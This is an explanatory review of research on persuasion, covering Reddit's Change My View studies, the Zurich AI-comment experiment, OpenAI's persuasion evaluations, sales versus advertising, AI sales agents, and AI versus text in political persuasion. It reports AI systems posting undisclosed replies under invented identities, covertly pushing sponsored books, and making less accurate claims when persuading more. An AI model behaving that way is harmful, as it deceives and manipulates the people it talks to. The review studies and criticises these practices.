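Discussion also doesn't always correct errors that everyone shares. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 students eight arguments like those in the later study, either alone or in groups. Groups got slightly more right overall, 6.1 out of 8 against 5.7 for students working alone. But groups did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as: no writer is an actress, some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is probably true, but it doesn't follow, because every writer could be a famous woman who isn't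 an actress. People have little reason to look for a flaw in an argument when they all accept its conclusion.

### Good reasons and plausible false ones

The puzzles provide good evidence that people accept sound reasons, even from strangers and even when confident in the opposite answer, but little evidence that a skilled talker can persuade anyone of anything. In four tests by Trouche and colleagues, nobody who had solved a puzzle gave up the right answer after reading an argument for the wrong one.

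However, those people had already worked out why they were right, and most people have not done that for their views on immigration or tax policy. Most people may be more like the participants who started with the wrong answer, many of whom changed their minds after reading a few sentences from a stranger. A persuader could mislead them with plausible but false reasons.

Groups sometimes settle on a wrong answer even when a member already has the right one. In one puzzle, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, or €10 on each sale, but many people say €10 because buying the stamp back for €80 after selling it for €70 looks like a €10 loss. Trouche and colleagues gave this puzzle to French ten-year-olds. In 13 groups, at least one child had the right answer before the discussion, but only eight of those groups settled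 on it. The children who were right may have been able to do the sum but not to explain the mistake in the other reasoning.

Political arguments are harder to check than this, because they depend on facts that people don't have. Suppose Tom tells Grace that a similar bus lane halved accidents in the next town. She can see that this would be a good reason to support the lane, but she can't check the figure on her doorstep. Even if she had a 70 per cent chance of spotting each false claim, at least one would almost certainly get past her if Tom made ten.

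But she would also catch about seven of them, and would probably stop believing Tom altogether. Making many false claims therefore helps a persuader only if listeners rarely notice them. The puzzles can't show how often people would notice, because participants had everything they needed to check the answer. This matters for AI systems, which sometimes make false claims and can make claims much faster than anyone can check them.

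In a group, someone else may know the fact that exposes a false claim. Grace would be better protected if a neighbour who opposed the lane were with her, but people usually talk to a canvasser or a chatbot alone.

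## What arguments on Reddit's Change My View show

Unlike logic puzzles, most of the things people argue about have no answer that anyone can check. Change My View, a forum on the discussion website Reddit, holds thousands of arguments about ordinary opinions, along with the poster's own verdict on which replies worked. A user posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasons, and others try to change the poster's mind. Under the forum's rules, if a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster is supposed to award it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change, and explain how their view changed.

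A reply on this forum falls between a leaflet and a doorstep conversation. The challenger writes it for one person who has already given reasons for their view and can answer. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018) described the forum as the only known dataset in which the people persuaded identify the arguments that changed their minds.

### How often posters change their minds

For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,600 discussions, containing 1.26 million posts and replies, from the forum's first three years. To study how the exchanges unfolded, they kept only discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the poster. Posters awarded a delta in about 30 per cent of these.

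Posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged it, although each extra challenger eventually added little. Posters might be giving in to numbers, or a larger crowd might be more likely to include someone with the right argument. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues compared branches of a discussion that had the same number of replies, from two to four. Branches with a single challenger won more deltas than branches with several. This counts against the first explanation and fits the idea that people have different objections and somebody has to find the right one.

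Replying early also helped. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and the advantage held among first-time users of the forum.

Challengers who exchanged a few replies with the poster did better than those who wrote once, but success was rare in longer exchanges. Only about one in 3,000 challengers who replied five times won a delta, and none of the 129 who replied more than five times did.

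The success rate could fall as exchanges get longer even if long arguments don't harden people's views, because posters who are open to persuasion tend to agree early, leaving mostly those who were never going to. Suppose 100 posters each argue with one challenger. Sixteen are open to persuasion, and each reply has an even chance of persuading them. The other 84 won't change their minds whatever anyone writes. The first reply persuades eight of the 100 posters, the second four of the remaining 92, the third two of 88, and the fourth one of 86. The success rate falls from 8 per cent to about 1 per cent, although the fourth reply is as good as the first.

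The early rise has a similar explanation, since a poster who answers a challenger at all is probably interested in what they have to say. Tan and colleagues make no causal claims.

### Which replies win

Tan and colleagues also studied wording by pairing each winning challenger with an unsuccessful one who had used similar words in reply to the same post. One poster, for example, argued that people should be allowed to drive at any speed as long as they weren't reckless. The unsuccessful challenger listed practical problems, such as how courts would decide who caused an accident. The challenger who won the delta described coming up behind a car doing 40 on a road where everyone else does 65, with barely time to react.

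Winning replies tended to be longer, calmer and more hedged, and to include more links to outside sources. The best single predictor of success was using different vocabulary from the original post. A reply in new words probably raises a point the poster had missed. This supports the view that conversation persuades by adding information at least as much as it supports the view that conversation persuades through responsiveness.

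Neither the length of a reply nor its wording predicted very well whether it would change the poster's mind. Given two replies, one of which had succeeded, the number of words alone picked the successful one about 60 per cent of the time, and measures of how the reply's wording related to the post's picked it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers cut both replies to the same length, the word count no longer helped, but the wording measures did almost as well as before.

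Predicting which posters would change their minds was harder still. People shown two posts did no better than chance at picking the one whose author later awarded a delta, and the researchers' best model barely beat guessing. Posters who wrote "I" were more open to changing their minds than those who wrote "we". Views about food and books shifted most readily, while views about government, or about sex and body weight, were among the most resistant. But knowing the topic did not improve the predictions, so these differences are weak evidence that moral or political opinions are especially hard to change.

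Experience didn't seem to help challengers. Frequent challengers changed posters' views more often than occasional ones, but their success rate did not rise as they wrote more. They may have been better from the start, or they may have taken on harder posts over time.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied argument strategies in about 3,000 posts from the same collection. A language model labelled which of ten strategies each reply used, and the researchers estimated how each strategy was related to winning a delta. A positive number in the table means a delta was more likely when a reply used the strategy.

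| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding a point or offering a compromise | +0.86 | Yes |
| Showing empathy | +0.39 | Yes |
| Establishing credibility | +0.07 | No |
| Appealing to emotion | +0.02 | No |
| Using logic and evidence | −0.16 | Yes |
| Challenging the poster's assumptions | −0.37 | Yes |
| Changing the subject | −0.48 | Yes |

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that conceding a point establishes common ground, which makes the poster readier to accept the evidence that follows. But challengers probably concede more when they disagree with only part of a post, and a poster who is mostly right can award a delta for a small correction. The empathy result is also hard to reconcile with the video-call experiment on immigration, in which sympathetic listening did not make the story more persuasive. That experiment assigned listening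 at random, so it is better evidence about cause and effect.

The negative result for evidence seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that links help, but the later study's category is much broader. It also covers analogies and appeals to logic, and Freeborn and colleagues warn that it may pick up replies that mention evidence without using it well. They also tested whether a language model could forecast a delta after reading part of a discussion. Its forecasts scored slightly worse than a simple reference forecast, even after they adjusted them using real outcomes.

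Personal stories are also common on the forum. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in the same discussions, includes the example of a poster who called "be yourself" useless advice. One person replied that they used to go on dates and act like the person they thought their date wanted. Nobody can check such a story on an anonymous forum, which became a serious problem in 2025.

### What a delta measures

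Posters on Change My View are unusually willing to reconsider, and they choose the subject. Few people will volunteer a belief they couldn't bear to give up, and Freeborn and colleagues note that polarising political topics are under-represented. A 30 per cent success rate on the forum is therefore weak evidence of how often a canvasser would persuade a voter at the door.

The delta is also a coarse measure. A poster can award one for abandoning a view entirely, qualifying it or learning of one exception, so deltas can't be converted into percentage points. No one asks posters again a month later, so the forum provides no evidence on whether their views stay changed. Some posters probably award deltas to thank a courteous stranger, and some who change their minds never come back to say so.

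Change My View provides better evidence of which of two replies a willing listener prefers than of how much conversation changes people's minds. It also has no comparison group of posters who received a leaflet or no message.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the forum. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software picked out new posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.

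In each case the software wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
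| AI, trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| People on the forum | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The 2.7 per cent is the rate for each direct reply to a post and Tan and colleagues' 30 per cent is the rate for each discussion, so the two are compatible. If 13 people reply to a post and each has an independent 2.7 per cent chance of winning a delta, there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.973¹³).

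The AI replies did very well, but the experiment did not randomise whether a post received a reply from an AI system or a person. The human figure is an average over everyone who replied, including people who wrote one hasty sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding those that were later deleted. Posters who leave a discussion up are probably more engaged and award deltas more readily, so the comparison is fair only if the human figure also excludes deleted posts. Replying quickly helps on this forum, but the researchers report that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for timing.

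The comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is more reliable because it was randomised. Giving the model the poster's likely age, politics and other traits added 1.2 points, far too little to distinguish from chance. Since the generic replies already addressed the reasons each poster had given, this suggests that fitting an argument to someone's demographic profile matters less than answering what they wrote. Training a model on winning human comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

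The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and they made it public in April 2025, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The accounts had also claimed invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Posters who gave a delta to one of these accounts may have been trusting an invented experience. The draft does not separate the replies that used such claims from the rest, so the delta rates can't be credited to argument alone.

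The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They said people there ask for arguments against their views, that the study would have been impossible if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to each other. The moderators said they often help researchers who ask first.

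The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator but judged the risks minimal and said it had no power to block publication. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The commission then promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments. According to 404 Media, the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that the researchers permanently stopped using the data. The draft has never been published as a paper, so its figures come from a short summary that other researchers can't check against the data.

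The draft reports that no user suggested the comments came from an AI system. Reddit, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*. Other people may have run similar accounts without announcing it, so researchers can no longer assume that recent comments on the forum come from humans.

### How OpenAI used the forum

According to its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI tested its models on the forum's arguments without posting anything there. It took existing posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated how persuasive each reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI reported that for o1 and three other models, a randomly chosen AI reply had roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. It set the threshold for clearly superhuman persuasion at 95 per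 cent.

The headline of Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* overstates the result. OpenAI compared replies, not users, and its evaluators judged arguments against someone else's opinion, so the test did not show anyone changing their mind. An outside judge may not know what will persuade the poster. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), language models that read a post and a reply as outside observers often disagreed with the posters about which replies deserved a delta. OpenAI's evaluators were people, but they were outside observers too. The test also involved no exchange, so it measured how well a model writes a single reply.

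In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, so its framework no longer calls for a persuasion test before each model release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify. It said it would rely instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse. The risk categories in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, and it may still use Change My View for this.

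## Personal selling compared with advertising

Marketing researchers can measure persuasion by what customers buy, whereas most surveys ask only for an opinion, and a delta on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView records only that a poster reports a changed view. Firms clearly believe that conversation sells. Jin and Lu (2021), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Salespeople*, cite an estimate that American companies spend $800 billion a year on salespeople, close to three times what they spend on advertising.

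### What an elasticity measures

Researchers usually compare selling and advertising by their elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in sales that follows a 1 per cent change in spending. Suppose a furniture maker sells $10 million of sofas a year and spends $900,000 on salespeople and $300,000 on advertising. If its selling elasticity is 0.31, spending 1 per cent more on salespeople ($9,000) raises sales by 0.31 per cent ($31,000). If its advertising elasticity is 0.12, spending 1 per cent more on advertising ($3,000) raises sales by 0.12 per cent ($12,000).

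Those two elasticities are averages from large meta-analyses. In 2010, Sönke Albers, Murali Mantrala and Shrihari Sridhar pooled 506 estimates for personal selling and found an average of 0.34, or 0.31 after correcting for differences in method. Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch (2011), in *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity*, pooled 872 estimates for advertising and found an average of 0.12.

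Salespeople therefore seem about two and a half times as effective as advertisements, but this doesn't mean that a dollar spent on them brings in more sales. The return on an extra dollar also depends on how much the firm already spends:

extra sales per extra dollar = elasticity × total sales ÷ current spending

For the furniture maker, an extra dollar brings in $3.44 when spent on salespeople and $4.00 when spent on advertising. Advertising brings in more despite its lower elasticity because the firm spends only a third as much on it, so a 1 per cent increase costs less.

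Both averages are probably too high. Across 48 studies of personal selling published between 2009 and 2021, the average elasticity was only 0.15, perhaps because customers can now look up much of what a salesperson used to tell them. For advertising, Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) argue in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* that earlier reviews took simple averages of published results, even though striking results are more likely to be published. Because imprecise studies tend to report larger effects, Korkames and colleagues estimated what a perfectly precise study would find. The average elasticity fell to 0.0008 in the short run and 0.03 in the long run, neither clearly different from zero. Under realistic conditions, their estimates range from 0.003 to 0.10, with internet advertising at the high end.

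The long-run figure is higher because some customers buy weeks or months after they see an advertisement. If a constant share of the effect carries over from each period to the next, the relationship is:

long-run elasticity = short-run elasticity ÷ (1 − share carried over)

In a 2011 review, Henningsen and colleagues estimated the elasticity of advertising at 0.09 in the short run and 0.19 in the long run, which implies that about half the effect carries over. The averages for selling cover only the short run, so they leave out customers who remember a visit and order later. Kanuri, Köhler and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Marketing Communication Carryover Effects* that firms need to estimate both the immediate effect and the carryover to set their budgets well.

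The last column of the table applies each short-run figure to the furniture maker.

| Pooled estimate | Short run | Long run | Extra sales per extra dollar, short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, Albers and colleagues | 0.31 | | $3.44 |
| Selling, studies from 2009 to 2021 | 0.15 | | $1.67 |
| Advertising, Sethuraman and colleagues | 0.12 | | $4.00 |
| Advertising, Henningsen and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.19 | $3.00 |
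| Advertising, Korkames and colleagues | 0.0008 | 0.03 | $0.03 |

The choice of advertising estimate matters more than the difference between selling and advertising. Comparing the last row with the first would be unfair, because the selling estimates might also shrink if researchers corrected them in the same way.

Comparing personal selling and advertising within one industry removes some of the differences between products. *Generalizations on the effectiveness of pharmaceutical promotional expenditures*, a meta-analysis of 781 effects, reports that promotion aimed at doctors generally has higher elasticities than advertising aimed at patients, though all are modest. But doctors write the prescriptions and patients can only ask for them, so the gap may reflect the audience as well as the channel.

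### Firms send salespeople where sales are already good

Few of these estimates come from randomised experiments. A sales manager usually sends the best people to the most promising customers, and those customers would have bought more anyway.

Jin and Lu measured the size of this bias at a Chinese maker of juice, yogurt and other cold drinks, using records from 231 supermarkets. The firm assigned a store one salesperson once its monthly orders passed a certain amount and a second once they passed three times that amount. Stores with a salesperson sold more than two and a half times as much as stores without one. After Jin and Lu used the assignment rule to correct for the firm's choices, the estimated effect of the first salesperson fell to about 16 per cent, and the second added about 11 per cent.

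The corrected figure still depends on the method. When Jin and Lu compared each store only with itself over time, salespeople seemed to make almost no difference. They suspect that this comparison understates the effect, because the firm also sent salespeople to promising stores whose sales were temporarily low. On their preferred estimate, salespeople brought in about four times their pay in revenue, which roughly breaks even if the firm's profit margin is 25 per cent. Salespeople also sorted the freezers and gave away drinks near their sell-by date, so some of the 16 per cent may not have come from talking to customers.

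Customers also affect who hears a sales pitch, since many don't answer the phone. Shin, Chan and Kalwani (2025), in *The Effect of Personal Selling on Customer Conversion under Partial Compliance*, studied an American company that wanted patients to have their medicines delivered instead of collecting them from a pharmacy. It emailed patients, sent some of them letters, and then phoned some of those. Whom it phoned depended partly on how busy its callers were, so the researchers could match patients it had tried to call with similar patients who had received only written messages.

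Only 15 to 17 per cent of patients answered the calls. The calls raised the number who switched by about 7 per cent among everyone the company tried to call, and by about 68 per cent among those who answered. Dividing the 7 per cent by the share who answered would give only 40 to 45 per cent, so the 68 per cent figure depends on the researchers' statistical model. By either estimate, the calls persuaded people whom the written messages had not, although a second letter might have persuaded some of them too. The company gained $1.34 in profit for each patient on the list who had been sent only emails before the call. Shin and colleagues estimate that it would have gained about $18 per patient if everyone had answered.

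### Adaptive selling

A salesperson who learns that a customer has two dogs can talk about a sofa's washable covers instead of its style. Weitz, Sujan and Sujan described this as adaptive selling. An advertisement can mention both features, but it can't be changed in response to what a customer says.

Most evidence that adaptive selling works comes from asking salespeople about themselves. In 1990, Rosann Spiro and Barton Weitz published a scale of 16 statements covering, for example, how readily a salesperson switches approaches when one isn't working. Salespeople who agree strongly with most of the statements count as highly adaptive.

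Salespeople who sell a lot may conclude that they are good at reading customers, whether or not they are. If they also rate their own performance, the two ratings will tend to agree even if adapting to customers achieves nothing. George Franke and Jeong-Eun Park examined this problem in a 2006 meta-analysis covering more than 31,000 salespeople. They found that adaptive salespeople did better by their own ratings, their managers' ratings and objective sales records. Putting the customer's interests first was linked to better performance only when salespeople rated themselves.

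Self-flattery is unlikely to explain the whole result, since adaptiveness was linked to sales records. But managers may give their best sellers more freedom to adapt, or clever and hard-working people may both adapt more and sell more. A later meta-analysis found that salespeople who were one standard deviation more adaptive scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on performance, and that such links varied with how researchers measured them. Finding out whether adapting itself raises sales would require the test described earlier, in which some sellers have to follow the best single script.

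### AI systems that sell

An early experiment suggested that customers were much less likely to buy from a machine if they knew it was one. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When the chatbots did not disclose that they were machines, they sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the same chatbots disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers who had been told were curt, ended the calls sooner, and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

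The calls asked people to renew loans and were highly structured, so even a skilled worker had little room to adapt. The result shows that a machine could deliver a script well in 2019, but it is weak evidence about open-ended conversations. The effect of disclosure was already smaller among customers who had used AI before.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. In one, 44,614 shoppers asked a question before buying. Some got answers from an AI chatbot, and the others got an automatic notice that no customer service was available, which was the retailer's normal practice. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent. More people bought something, but those who bought did not spend more.

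The same retailer also used AI to improve its one-way messages. Richer product descriptions and better handling of search queries raised sales by about 2 to 3 per cent, while AI-written phone notifications and titles for Google advertisements had no detectable effect. The chatbot had a larger effect, but without it shoppers would have received no answer at all, whereas the AI-written notifications mostly replaced messages that people had already written. Only about 40 per cent of the shoppers assigned to those notifications received them, and the chatbot's shoppers were already interested enough to ask a question. The experiment therefore shows the value of answering customers, and a good page of frequently asked questions might have provided some of that value.

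Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, come closer to separating the effects of conversation from those of persuasion. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a large catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Others talked to an AI system that either listed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to choose them.

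| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI chat, listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI chat, persuading | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI chat, persuading, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI chat, persuading but told to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Of the books each person named as promoted, the last column gives the average share that really were, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Moving from a search page to a chat made no clear difference by itself, but the AI system's success more than doubled when it was told to persuade. Nobody read a fixed sales pitch for the same books, so the experiment can't show whether the persuading system succeeded by adapting to each reader or by praising the sponsored books. Warnings and labels did not clearly reduce its success,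 unlike disclosure in 2019. But people in this experiment learned that the system was promoting products, whereas the customers in 2019 learned that the caller was a machine.

The largest trial is also the one whose author has the greatest stake in the result. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, an AI sales agent made by the company Tannenbaum runs, on 100 websites selling products and services such as furniture and hotel stays. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no AI agent, Javo, a general-purpose model (GPT-5.2) or, on some sites, human chat staff. Both AI sellers told visitors that they were AI. Visitors offered Javo brought in 10 per cent more revenue than visitors offered no AI agent, although only 8 per cent of those offered Javo sent it a message.

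Javo and the general model had the same chat window, product information and tools, so differences in sales should come from what they wrote. Among visitors who started a chat, Javo's were about 22 per cent more likely to buy or take a similar step, such as booking a consultation. Javo asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything in 82 per cent of its conversations, compared with 61 per cent for the general model, and resolved an objection in 60 per cent, compared with 39 per cent. These differences fit the theory of adaptive selling, but a customer who is about to buy is also easier to satisfy, so some of them may result from the sales rather than cause them.

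Javo's visitors brought in 10 per cent more revenue than those with no agent and 16.9 per cent more than those offered the general model. If both figures are right, offering the general model reduced revenue by about 6 per cent compared with offering nothing. Poor advice might put customers off, but the result is odd because the online retailer found the opposite with an older model.

On the 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26 per cent of people who chatted with Javo bought something or took a similar step, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, against $3.40 for a human one. Visitors knew before they wrote anything whether they would be chatting with Javo or a person, so different kinds of people may have started each type of chat. Still, disclosure didn't have the effect it had on the loan calls. The shoppers had come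 to the site themselves and could ignore the chat window, whereas the borrowers had answered a call from a stranger.

### How buyers differ from voters

Sellers can check whether people act on what they hear, as charities do when they count donations to compare AI fundraisers with canvassers. Sellers can also check whether people regret their purchases. At the online retailer, neither returns nor customer ratings got worse when the chatbot answered questions. On the sites that used Javo, customers returned 4.0 per cent of orders, compared with 4.1 per cent with no agent. The extra sales therefore probably didn't come from persuading people to buy things they didn't want.

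Sellers also meet many of their customers again. The drinks firm's staff worked in the same shops for months, and a regular customer who has had one bad recommendation can ignore the next. But a canvasser who exaggerates is unlikely to see the voter again. Repeated contact may therefore make salespeople more honest and more trusted. If so, selling is a poor guide to what a stranger can achieve in a single visit.

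The biggest difference is that most customers, like most patients in the counselling trials, already want something. Someone who asks an online shop whether a coat is waterproof has nearly decided to buy a coat. Answering the question removes an obstacle without changing what the person values.

The e-book experiment supports this distinction. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between those whom the AI system had persuaded and those who had used the search page. The system changed which book people picked without making them value having a book more. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the system had tried to persuade. Readers choosing among unfamiliar titles are more like voters in a primary,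 who cannot choose by party label, than voters in a general election.

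## Dialogue and one-way text compared directly

Canvassers, counsellors and salespeople rarely make the same case both in writing and in person, so studies of their work can't separate the effect of the back-and-forth from the effects of everything else that comes with it. An AI system can make the same case in a message to one person and in conversation with another, and researchers can assign people to either at random. In the largest such comparison, conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a short message. Most of the smaller comparisons found no clear difference.

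### A 200-word message against nine minutes of conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. About 42,000 British adults took part, some more than once. They rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them, and afterward rated the position again. The control group mostly had placebo conversations on subjects such as cats and dogs.

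Two of the experiments also had groups who read a message of about 200 words. GPT-4o wrote it for 1,503 people in the first experiment, and GPT-4.5 wrote it for 926 people in the third. These messages moved readers 6.1 and 6.9 points. Conversations with the same models moved people a further 2.94 and 3.60 points, the gains of 41 and 52 per cent mentioned earlier. (On the researchers' own figures, the first gain is nearer 48 per cent.)

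About half the readers got a message that the model wrote after seeing their initial rating and written reasons. The model had no more information about people at the start of a conversation than it had when writing those messages, but in a conversation it could respond to what they said next.

A month later, the researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again. The paper's main text reports how much of the conversation's effect remained, and its supplement also gives the figures for the message.

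| GPT-4o, first experiment | Effect straight away (points) | Effect after a month (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 200-word message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

The conversation lost almost all of its lead over the message. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final gap is uncertain by nearly 2 points either way, so the conversation may have kept a small advantage. A second set of conversations in the same experiment kept 42 per cent of their effect, but there was no message to compare them with.

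People who read the message for a minute kept a larger share of the change than people who talked for nine minutes. This does not fit well with the idea that a conversation's effect lasts longer because people think harder during it. A campaign that contacts voters a month before an election might do about as well with the message as with a conversation.

### Facts, strategies and training

The researchers also tested what made some conversations more persuasive than others by randomly giving the AI one of eight instructions. The simplest, to be as persuasive as it could, moved people 8.3 points. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, more than any other.

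Two strategies from canvassing, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. The deep canvassing instruction told the AI to draw out the person's views at length before arguing. Storytelling was a separate strategy, so the instruction tested something close to sympathetic listening without the story. The video-call experiment on immigration had already found that such listening adds little persuasion. The researchers caution that these approaches may work better for human persuaders, for example if people find an AI less empathetic.

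Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the AI versions tested, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so strategies that produced more claims may also have increased persuasion in other ways.

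Longer exchanges did not make up for having fewer facts. In the first experiment, among people about whom the AI had no advance information, those who talked to the deep canvassing version wrote 7.9 messages on average, while those who talked to the version that concentrated on facts wrote 6.8. The longer conversations were less persuasive. Since the AI's instructions were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that more turns alone aren't enough to make a conversation more persuasive.

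Telling the AI about the person in advance also did little. Depending on the experiment, it was given their initial rating, their reasons, and details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, which suggests that a profile adds little once the conversation has begun. It doesn't show that replying to people is useless, because even the versions without this information could read what the person typed.

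The training method mattered more than the amount of computing power. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and had the AI send that one. An early version of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that this raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.

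The researchers estimate that an AI system combining the best model, instruction and training could have moved people 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. These figures can't be compared with the 6 or 7 points for an ordinary message, because no group read a text improved in the same way.

The most persuasive versions were also less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The errors don't seem to be why these versions were more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more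 persuasive.

### Experiments that found no gain from the exchange

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a different result a year earlier. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of Americans on immigration (1,862 people) and on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). They compared four approaches:

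- one generic message
- one message tailored to the person's background and politics
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn conversation based on motivational interviewing, in which the AI introduced no new arguments

The control groups read or chatted about board games. The approaches moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points. The generic message, which the researchers had expected to persuade least, did as well as the argumentative conversation. Motivational interviewing, which they had expected to persuade most, was generally the weakest and had no clear effect on views on immigration. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the AI's position followed a similar pattern.

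To check that the comparison was fair, the researchers had a model summarise the main argument each participant received. The summaries differed by political direction but overlapped heavily across the four approaches. The argumentative conversation did no better than the generic message, even though the AI could reply and knew the person's background.

The motivational interviewing result is harder to interpret. It fits the earlier suggestion that the method transfers badly from patients to opponents of a policy, but it is weaker evidence about conversation in general because the AI could not use arguments available to the other versions.

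The experiment could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 to 2 points. If conversation were 50% more persuasive than a message, as in the British experiments, it would add only 1.25 to 2 points to an effect of 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues could easily have missed a gain that small, though they would have detected one of 3 points.

The topic is a more likely reason for the smaller effects than the model. Americans had already heard a great deal about immigration, while the British experiments covered 707 positions, many of which participants had probably never thought about. An older or weaker model probably doesn't explain the difference, because conversations with GPT-3.5, which is older than GPT-4, moved people 8.5 points in the British experiments.

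In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale instead of to one side, and excluded anyone who began in the middle. In his first experiment, 811 Americans could chat with GPT-4o for six minutes about support for Ukraine. The persuasive version left people 0.39 steps closer to the middle than a neutral version did, or about 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the effect remained a month later in a survey that participants had no obvious reason to connect with the first. But Walter had told the neutral version to make people more confident in their opinions, so part of the difference may come from that version hardening their views.

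His second experiment, on immigration, had no neutral version. One group read a list of arguments, another chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list, and a third chatted with a person who could use the list and earned a dollar for succeeding. Each group had about 280 people. Those who read the list moved furthest towards the middle, but none of the differences was clear.

Walter's design favoured the text in two ways. The list had ten arguments, five for each side, and reading the best points of both sides is a natural way to become more moderate. People who read the list also received more arguments, because the AI used only about four of them in a typical conversation. Those who talked to the AI enjoyed the experience more and thought it addressed their concerns better, but, as in the video-call experiment, this did not lead to a larger change of opinion.

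In these conversations, each extra argument from the AI was associated with less opinion change, which seems to contradict the British finding about claims. But Walter did not randomise the number of arguments. Someone who keeps objecting will hear more arguments and is also less likely to change their mind, so the number of arguments may be a result of resistance.

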